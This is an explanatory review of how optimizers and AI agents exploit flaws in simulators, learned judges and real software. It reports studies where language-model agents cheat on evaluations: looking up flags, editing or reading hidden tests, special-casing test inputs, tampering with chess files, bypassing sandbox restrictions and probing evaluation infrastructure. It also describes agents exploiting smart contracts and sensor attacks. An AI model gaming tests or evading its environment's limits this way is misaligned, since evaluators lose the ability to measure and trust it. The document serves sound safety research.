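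The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C temperature range the chip had been exposed to during evolution. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. When he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. He suspected that it might fail on another chip but did not report trying one. Lehman and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's specific temperature.

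### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio* (2002), describe an experiment in which some circuits scored well without doing the job. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, but he provided none. He used a board with programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in any arrangement. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

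Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation would have given the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. He foresaw that circuits might score by picking up the hum of British mains electricity, which is 50 cycles per second, so his formula gave no credit for frequencies of 60 or below.

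The hardware had no protection against radio waves. Some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. This was a measurement exploit, because the score did not distinguish signals the circuit generated from signals it received.

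A simulation of the board would have contained no radio waves unless someone had programmed them in. Bird and Layzell argue that this makes it practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a new kind of sensor, since a programmer has to decide in advance what the simulated parts can respond to. An exploit was therefore possible in the laboratory that would not have been possible in an ordinary simulator, which is strong evidence against the claim that reality contains nothing comparable to a simulator bug.

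Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. The reality gap also appeared in reverse. The successful oscillators did not oscillate in simulation, even though the researchers included the stray capacitance they expected in the real board.

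Bird and Layzell do not report testing the circuit in another room, but it relies on radio waves from nearby computers and would presumably fail if someone switched those computers off.

### How much fragility protects

This fragility is the best argument for the artifact reading in light of the hardware experiments. The exploits were physically real, but they depended on particular transistors, temperatures and nearby equipment. An exploit that stops working when someone unplugs a soldering iron poses little threat to systems elsewhere. Moving it to another laboratory could easily break it, much as moving a simulator exploit to a robot does.

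However, an exploit's fragility does little to protect a system if the optimizer can run on that system. When Thompson moved his population of circuits to the new region of the chip, the former best circuit got worse, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours at five seconds per test, the best circuit was perfect again.

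Thompson also proposed making the circuits less fragile by testing each one on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. This is domain randomization with real hardware. It would remove exploits that depend on one particular chip, but any that survived would probably work on most chips of that type.

Some solutions found on physical devices are robust from the start. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, a case Lehman and colleagues include in their collection. Some robots backed into the light and others spun towards it. Spinning looked inefficient, but it was less sensitive to differences between individual robots than the textbook steering method, and it got them stuck in corners less often. The robots did reach the light, so they were not cheating.

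The circuit experiments are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could find such flaws in a few attempts. Thompson's optimizer had most of the advantages of a simulator, because no setting could damage the chip, a reset cleared it before each test, and nobody interfered during roughly 250,000 tests.

### Robots and learned judges

No single measurement, such as a voltage, shows whether a kitchen robot has done its task, so someone has to judge. Researchers increasingly use a learned judge, usually a vision-language model, that rates the robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. These judges make many mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a range of models on footage of real robots and found that none did well across all tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 13 failure detectors in which the best had a balanced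 accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

Some of a judge's errors average out when it only ranks trained robots, but when it supplies the training reward, a single type of failure that it scores highly can be enough to mislead the robot. *No Free Checker*, a September 2026 survey of such judges, calls the question of how far robots can exploit them "largely undeveloped".

In *Robometer* (2026), a physical robot arm succeeded at its task 20% of the time before training. After up to 45 minutes of practice, it reached 85% with the Robometer judge but only 55% with a judge from the RoboReward project. The RoboReward judge often assigned the top score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

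Robometer had a similar weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran each kind of policy for 120 trials on a physical arm without further training.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
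| Actual task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer's score nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures compared with training on actual completion, an increase of 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). The behaviour persisted after the move to hardware, as expected of a measurement exploit.

The cause is easy to miss because Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. On the starting policy's attempts in simulation, it gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. But the average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved very little. Luo and colleagues model training as a trade-off between raising the score and staying close to the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible attempt $\tau$, with score $r(\tau)$, a probability

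$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to where it started. When $\beta$ is large, any outcome that scores above the overall average becomes more common. Here that included both opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one. A researcher who checked only whether the success rate was rising would have seen nothing wrong.

Luo and colleagues also used this reasoning to make predictions before training a simulated arm to stack cubes. The details differ because stacking the wrong cube competes mainly with stacking the right one. The team predicted that one of three arrangements would make wrong-cube stacks more common. In that arrangement, such stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, and in the other two they fell to zero.

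Their correction relies on the simulator. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, renders the images again and uses Robometer to score the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. A robot that trains in a real kitchen can't reset part of the scene this way, so in this case the simulator made an exploit easier to prevent.

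Other robots have exploited the camera's view. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, six of them on a physical arm, with a learned judge as the only source of reward. When the judge was GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, policies learned to position the camera or the objects so that the judge reported success, much like the simulated hand that hovered in front of its camera. One of the cameras was on the robot's wrist, so moving the arm also changed the images the judge received.

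Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause. False reports of success by the judge caused 42% of the failures when GPT-5 was the judge, compared with 9% for their own judge, whose training data included failed attempts. These figures combine simulated and physical robots, and each physical task had only one training run, so they don't show how often the problem occurred on the real arm.

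### Deliberate attacks on sensors

Security researchers have fooled sensors much more thoroughly than these robots did. One method is the physical adversarial example, an object altered so that a recognition program misclassifies it. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published a method for computing where to place black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a neural network would classify it as a speed limit sign. They optimized the pattern over many viewing distances and angles, so it kept working as a car-mounted camera approached. They had trained the network themselves. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab attacked a commercial system, using a few small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane.

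An attacker can also send a sensor a false signal. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas at Austin took a yacht off course, with its owner's permission, by overpowering the satellite signals its GPS receiver relied on. The navigation display falsely showed the yacht drifting, and each time the crew corrected course, the yacht moved further from its intended route. Manufacturers have since changed their sensors and software, so these demonstrations do not show how often such attacks would succeed against current systems.

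Human researchers devised most attacks of this kind. They chose the target, often studied its internals, and placed the stickers or built the transmitter. The attacks show that people can fool sensors, but not that an AI agent will do so unprompted.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which robots evolved false signals that nobody had designed. Sara Mitri and others evolved groups of real and simulated robots that had to find food and avoid poison, both marked by red lights that looked alike from a distance. Each robot had a blue light that the others could see. In some experiments, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue at the poison. The researchers had rewarded the robots only for finding food and avoiding poison, but competition made it useful to mislead other robots' sensors.

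## Counts of exploitable flaws in real systems and in simulators

Adrian Thompson's tone detector occupied 100 logic cells in the corner of one chip. An AI agent inside a company's network may be able to reach thousands of programs, and it needs only one usable flaw. Its chances of finding one depend on how much software it can reach as well as how carefully people wrote it.

### Present, exploitable, reachable and useful

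The claim that real systems are full of flaws can refer to flaws that are present, exploitable, reachable by a particular agent, or useful to it. For example, suppose a program that opens image files has a mistake in how it handles memory. The flaw is present from the moment a programmer writes it. It is exploitable if someone can construct a file that makes the program do what its makers meant to prevent, such as run an attacker's code. It is reachable if the agent can get that file to the program, and useful if exploiting it helps with the agent's task. Taking over an image viewer doesn't help an agent that wants a higher test score, unless the viewer runs on the machine that stores the answers.

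Few flaws meet all four conditions. Suppose that a system has 1,000 flaws and 10% of them are exploitable. The agent can reach 5% of those, and 2% of the ones it can reach would help with its task. The expected number of usable flaws is then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1,$$

so roughly one such system in ten would contain a flaw that this agent could use.

Large systems give an agent more chances. If a system has $n$ independent components, and each has a probability $q$ of containing a flaw that meets all four conditions, the chance that the system contains at least one is

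$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for 100 components, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Restricting the agent to 50 components would lower the chance to about 5%.

This calculation assumes that the components are independent. If all 1,000 run the same program, they either all have the flaw or all lack it, so the chance that at least one has it falls back to 0.1%. But if the flaw is there, it makes every component exploitable. Real networks fall between these two cases because they run many different programs and many copies of each.

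### Errors in physics engines

PhyFu, by Xiao, Liu and Wang, is one of the few systematic attempts to count simulator errors. It tested four engines: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated bouncing balls and one other scene, such as a robot arm, from 10,000 starting states per scene. Of the 80,000 tests, 5,932 (7.4%) gave wrong results.

One check relies on a property of simple physical systems. Without friction or chaos, two different starting states can't lead to exactly the same final state under the same forces. If the engine produces the same final state from both, it has made a mistake. Another check concerns gradients, which many modern engines calculate so that an optimizer can predict how a small change at the start would affect the outcome. Following correct gradients from a starting state close to a known solution should lead back to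 that solution.

One bug can spoil thousands of tests, so the 5,932 wrong results are not a count of separate flaws. By publication, the researchers had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. The researchers also marked 341 of the results as possible false alarms.

Some of the bugs would be more useful to an agent than others. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each push twice and doubled the system's total momentum. An agent rewarded for distance could gain from that, as Sims's paddling creatures did from a similar bug. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, much like the simulator in which soft robots sank into the floor. The bugs described in Taichi and Warp produced wrong gradients, which would mislead the optimizer but give the agent no free energy. Xiao and colleagues looked for errors but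 did not train agents to exploit them, so their results don't show how many of the flaws an agent could use.

Some bugs needed rare conditions, such as several simultaneous collisions. When the tool used earlier results to choose its next tests, it found at least 13% more errors in every setting, and 195% more in one. A search that keeps whatever scores well could therefore encounter errors more often than random testing suggests.

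### Flaws on the public record

Most counts for real software come from the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly known flaw a number. The total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 that afternoon, while the tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 for all of 2025.

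Microsoft's monthly security updates grew as well. The September release fixed 974 flaws, then a record, according to Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). In October, Krebs on Security reported more than 1,400. Trackers count these releases slightly differently. For July, Qualys lists 570 flaws and The Stack (2026) lists more than 630.

VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to searches with AI, which find flaws that were often there all along, so the increase does not mean that software became twice as bad in a year. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Administrative changes also contributed. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of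 flaws and attacks, notes that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers.

VulnCheck reports that about 1.4% of recorded flaws are known to have been used in attacks. It also reports that this share has stayed stable while the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Google's researchers also counted more exploited flaws, 141 in the first eight months of 2026 compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). The small share seems to support the artifact reading, since nearly all recorded flaws apparently do no harm, but the number that are exploited is growing.

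The share of flaws that attackers exploit is also a poor estimate of the share that they could exploit. Attackers don't need every flaw, so they choose a few that work well on valuable targets. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, and VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies as decoys. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attacks on five flaws began within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks, which used only six of the new flaws and two older ones. None of the eight appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, so such catalogues can also miss attacks.

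Published exploit code gives another rough measure of how many flaws are exploitable. VulnCheck (2026) found such code for more than 10,000 of the flaws recorded in 2025, about a fifth of the total, but much of the AI-generated code did not work. Attackers had used about 1% of the 2025 flaws by the end of that year. The exploitable share could lie between these two figures, or above both if many flaws are exploitable but have no published exploit code.

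CVE counts leave out many weaknesses that an agent could use, such as the weak passwords that let some AI agents into real systems in 2026. They also omit most flaws in companies' private systems. Anthropic alone fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

### What counts as a real flaw

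In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for its open-source work as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
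| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed as real 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. "Real" means little more than that the flaw is present, and includes flaws that maintainers probably won't fix, for example because they affect code that an attacker can't normally reach. The reviewed findings weren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritised those that looked most serious, so the 94.2% rate can't be assumed to hold for all 37,966 candidates.

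Maintainers apply a stricter test. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists questions maintainers must answer, including whether a finding is only an ordinary bug, whether anyone can reach the faulty component, and whether the finding falls outside what the project tries to protect. Among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic by early November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but low severity.

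Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that two companies in the project, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into serious exploits. So whether a flaw is exploitable depends partly on the attacker. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

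Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, new high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to \$100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

The repair figures are more disputed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger and another 4,866 marked as reported to maintainers. The dashboard gives 629 as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 are all the reported flaws that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched. It adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain VulnCheck's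 sharp tone.

On either count, most reported flaws remain unpatched, though the patched share rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. In May, the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves money according to fixed rules. In November 2025, an attacker took more than \$120 million from users of Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, by exploiting a smart contract error that rounded numbers in the wrong direction. Sims had warned that evolving creatures would exploit this kind of error in his simulator.

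Anthropic cites the Balancer case in a December 2025 study with MATS, a research training programme. The study tested AI agents on contracts that attackers had already stolen funds from. The agents worked on complete local copies of the blockchains, so the simulator and the target ran the same contract code. According to CryptoRank, each agent had one hour to find a flaw, write a working exploit and raise its own balance above a set minimum. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 of 405 contracts.

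The models' training data could have included accounts of many of those thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 2025. Agents exploited 19 of them and took a simulated \$4.6 million, CyberInsider reports.

Every contract in the set was known to have a flaw, so these success rates of around half don't measure how common flaws are. A separate search gives a better estimate. Agents examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two that they could exploit, or about one in 1,400. At that rate, if contracts were independent, a group of 1,000 would have about a 50% chance of containing at least one flaw that these agents could find. The true rate may be higher, since the agents could have missed some flaws.

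This test covers all four conditions, which counts of recorded flaws rarely do. A successful exploit shows that the flaw was present and exploitable. The agent could reach it by sending transactions, as any user can, and the flaw was useful because the agent's task was to take money.

Using GPT-5 for the whole search cost about \$3,476 and brought in \$3,694 of simulated revenue, a net gain of only \$109 per exploit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions*. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Cheaper or better models would make the search more profitable. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had exploited every flaw it was tested on in Anthropic's smart-contract benchmark, according to Epoch AI.

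The study weakens one argument for the artifact reading, that real systems are protected because attackers are penalized for failed attempts. An agent with an exact copy of a contract can fail as often as it likes in private, then send a single transaction to the real blockchain. The transaction could still fail if somebody had since changed or emptied the contract. But the weaknesses the agents found also existed outside the test. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Shows AI Agents Can Autonomously Execute Lucrative Smart-Contract Exploits* reports that within days a real attack mirrored one of the two new exploits.

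Few other targets are so easy to copy. A bank's software, for example, is private, and a copy of the system would also have to include the bank's staff and fraud checks. The researchers also told the agents to steal, so the results don't show whether an agent with another task would look for such flaws.

### Whether repair uses up the supply

Security researchers were arguing about how many flaws software contains long before AI could search for them. If flaws are sparse, finding and fixing them soon leaves attackers with little to use, but if they are dense, each repair hardly affects an attacker's chances.

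Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that the available data showed no clear improvement in software from finding and fixing flaws. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion the following year in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. People reported flaws in its oldest code less and less often, as one would expect if the supply were running out. The supply ran out slowly, though, and the median flaw in that code survived for at least 2.6 years after the study's starting point.

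In 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy newly found software flaws at very high prices and publish them. He recognised that this would work only if flaws were sparse. Schneier thought they were plentiful and that different countries' agencies would therefore mostly find different ones. He added that some flaws are much easier to find than others, and that tools which remove whole classes of easy flaws greatly improve security.

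*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study, supported the view that flaws are dense. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were not publicly known. The exploits and their underlying flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed the flaw. Within a year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stock.

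Rediscovery is informative because it gives a way to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to count fish. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, an independent search finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two teams find 100 flaws each and have 50 in common, there are probably about 200 altogether. If they have only two in common, the estimate is 5,000.

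Rediscovery became more common in 2026. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws it has reported. More overlap lowers the formula's estimate of the supply of flaws, but the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that the searches are independent. Similar models probably find similar flaws, which would produce a large overlap even if many harder flaws remained.

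Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. The increase is therefore weak evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

Curl offers the best evidence that repairs can exhaust a program's exploitable flaws. It is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview examined it. Only one of the model's first five findings was a genuine vulnerability, and its severity was low. This is roughly what one would expect if curl had few serious flaws left, or at least few that such tools can find.

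The evidence from Firefox is more ambiguous. Version 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview, according to the technology site devtake. People had searched Firefox for flaws for many years, so finding this many more suggests that many had remained. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said the model found no entirely new classes of flaw. Later searches would have to find fewer flaws with the same effort to show that the supply is shrinking.

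New code also adds flaws. If programmers add $a$ flaws a year and repairs remove a fraction $r$ of the current stock a year, the stock settles at about $a/r$. With 100 new flaws a year, removing 20% of the stock each year leaves about 500 flaws, and removing 80% leaves 125. Better searching lowers the number but doesn't bring it to zero, and faster coding raises it.

A patch also protects only those who install it. Google's researchers attribute the rise in exploited flaws in 2026 mainly to attackers' rapid use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in previously unknown ones. They think attackers may be using AI to compare patched software with the older version, which shows where the flaw was and how to exploit it against anyone who has not yet updated.

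## Controlled experiments with language-model agents in real software

In the smart-contract experiments, researchers told the agents to steal. Other experiments give an agent an honest task and record whether it cheats. The agent works in an ordinary operating system with a command line, real programming languages and sometimes an internet connection. Any flaw it exploits is in working software, as in OpenAI's update-time task.

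The software in these experiments is real, and only the task and the stakes are artificial. Researchers choose the goal, write the rules and sometimes leave an answer where the agent can find it. Nobody is supposed to lose money or data if the agent cheats. The agents also get few attempts. Thompson's optimizer ran about 250,000 tests on its chip, while the coding agents in two of the experiments below had at most 20 or 50 steps.

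### Capture the flag

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The study uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find a secret string, the flag, by reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a security flaw. Because the tasks involve hacking, AISI counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the task's stated scope or breaks an explicit rule. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

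A separate language model read the full record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat. AISI tested this monitor on examples people had already identified. The monitor may have missed other cases, so AISI treats the counts as a lower bound. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that each model had 475 runs.

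| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

With 475 runs, chance could move each figure up or down by two or three percentage points, and by more if the runs repeat a smaller set of tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

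The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for leaks, and attacked machines other than the target, including the ones they were running on. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched online, while Anthropic's mostly bypassed their test environment's restrictions. Looking up a flag is a measurement exploit, because the score depends only on whether the string is correct. Gaining extra privileges on the host machine is closer to a dynamics exploit, because it requires a flaw in working software. AISI counted attempts, so its rates don't show how often such a flaw existed.

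AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. Mythos Preview, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, cheated least. AISI concludes that cheating depends substantially on the details of a model's training, not just on its raw capability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed its specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. However, that training also made the models more capable, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of capability from other effects of training.

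### Attempts and successes

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had searched records of its own past tests for successful cheating. Several language models reviewed each record, and people checked every successful case that the agency reported.

Successful cheating was rare. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, agents solved the task by cheating in 0.3% of records, usually by finding a published answer online. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real open-source software, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of records and by fooling the tests in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on the agency's own version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular known flaw to produce some effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. GPT-4o instead sent the server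 an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding.

Attempts to cheat were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it checked on Cybench had tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but the scoring program restores the original tests before grading. This supports the careful version of the artifact reading, because agents kept trying to cheat and the systems mostly had no flaw they could exploit. However, the models were from 2025 or earlier.

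Cheating changed the overall result for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

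METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting such runs as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

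The estimate varies so much because it depends on a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose that the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that completes 45% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. If it completes 80% of them, the horizon is 256 hours. Reclassifying a few runs on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate enormously.

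METR does not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In one test, AISI accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service, and the attempt set off a security alert. AISI reports that no information leaked, but it thinks the attempt could have worked against a less secure system. Defenders of the artifact reading can object that an agent with no legitimate way to succeed is not in a normal situation.

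*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two existing collections and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. One task asks for a program that counts certain whole numbers, and the correct answer for one input is 2. The altered test expects 3, so a correct program fails. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, which makes cheating easy to count.

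GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks altered so that one test expected a wrong value, and 54% of those altered so that two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected value. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned whatever the test expected. GPT-5 created a type of object that counted as equal to any piece of text in order to satisfy two contradictory tests.

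The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, it cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On SWE-bench, it still cheated on 54% of tasks with contradictory tests under a similarly strict prompt. Giving it a way to abandon the task and call for human help reduced that to 9%. The same option reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

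Zhong and colleagues also hid the tests from the agents. This reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

A high cheating rate on ImpossibleBench is a poor guide to how often a model cheats elsewhere. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found that four newer models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking.

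In Palisade Research's 2025 chess study, by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, language models played against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, so winning honestly was close to impossible. The models could also access the files that stored the game. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), in a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models such as o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 edited these files instead of losing. In that summary, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after a hint that normal play would not work.

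Editing a stored chess position is like moving the pieces while the opponent looks away, but in real software. The agent didn't need to find a rare flaw to do this, because it already had access to the files. The study used only one game and was designed so that winning conflicted with playing fairly.

### Solvable tasks and clearer rules

To answer the objection about impossible tasks, Roth and colleagues used 89 terminal tasks that they had not made impossible. They added an "admin" folder containing each task's reference solution and hidden tests, and used software to record each time an agent opened those files. They then ran five agents on every task with different instructions. The table shows how often each agent opened or altered the files.

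| Model | No added instruction | Warned to avoid an unspecified hack | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates dishonesty. A note in the folder explained what the files were but didn't explicitly forbid reading them, and a developer who found a similar file in a real project might reasonably read it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

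A clear ban works well for most models, as the last column shows. But a designer can only ban an exploit they know about, and simulator bugs and security flaws usually come as a surprise. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the general warning in the middle column as the most realistic condition, and all five agents still cheated under it. Even a specific ban can leave a gap. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that executing the files might still be acceptable.

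CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that some of the agency's rules had been unclear. Its Cybench prompts had not told agents that they couldn't look up answers online. Its CVE-Bench prompts had not said that agents must use the specified flaw, so flooding the server broke no stated rule about how to crash it. CAISI's *Background* explains that the agency counts such cases anyway because they make the test a worse measure of skill, whether or not the model understood what the testers wanted. The count therefore can't show that a model knowingly broke a rule.

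Misunderstanding may also explain some of the cheating in AISI's study, even though its tasks came with stated rules. When AISI asked models about their actions afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

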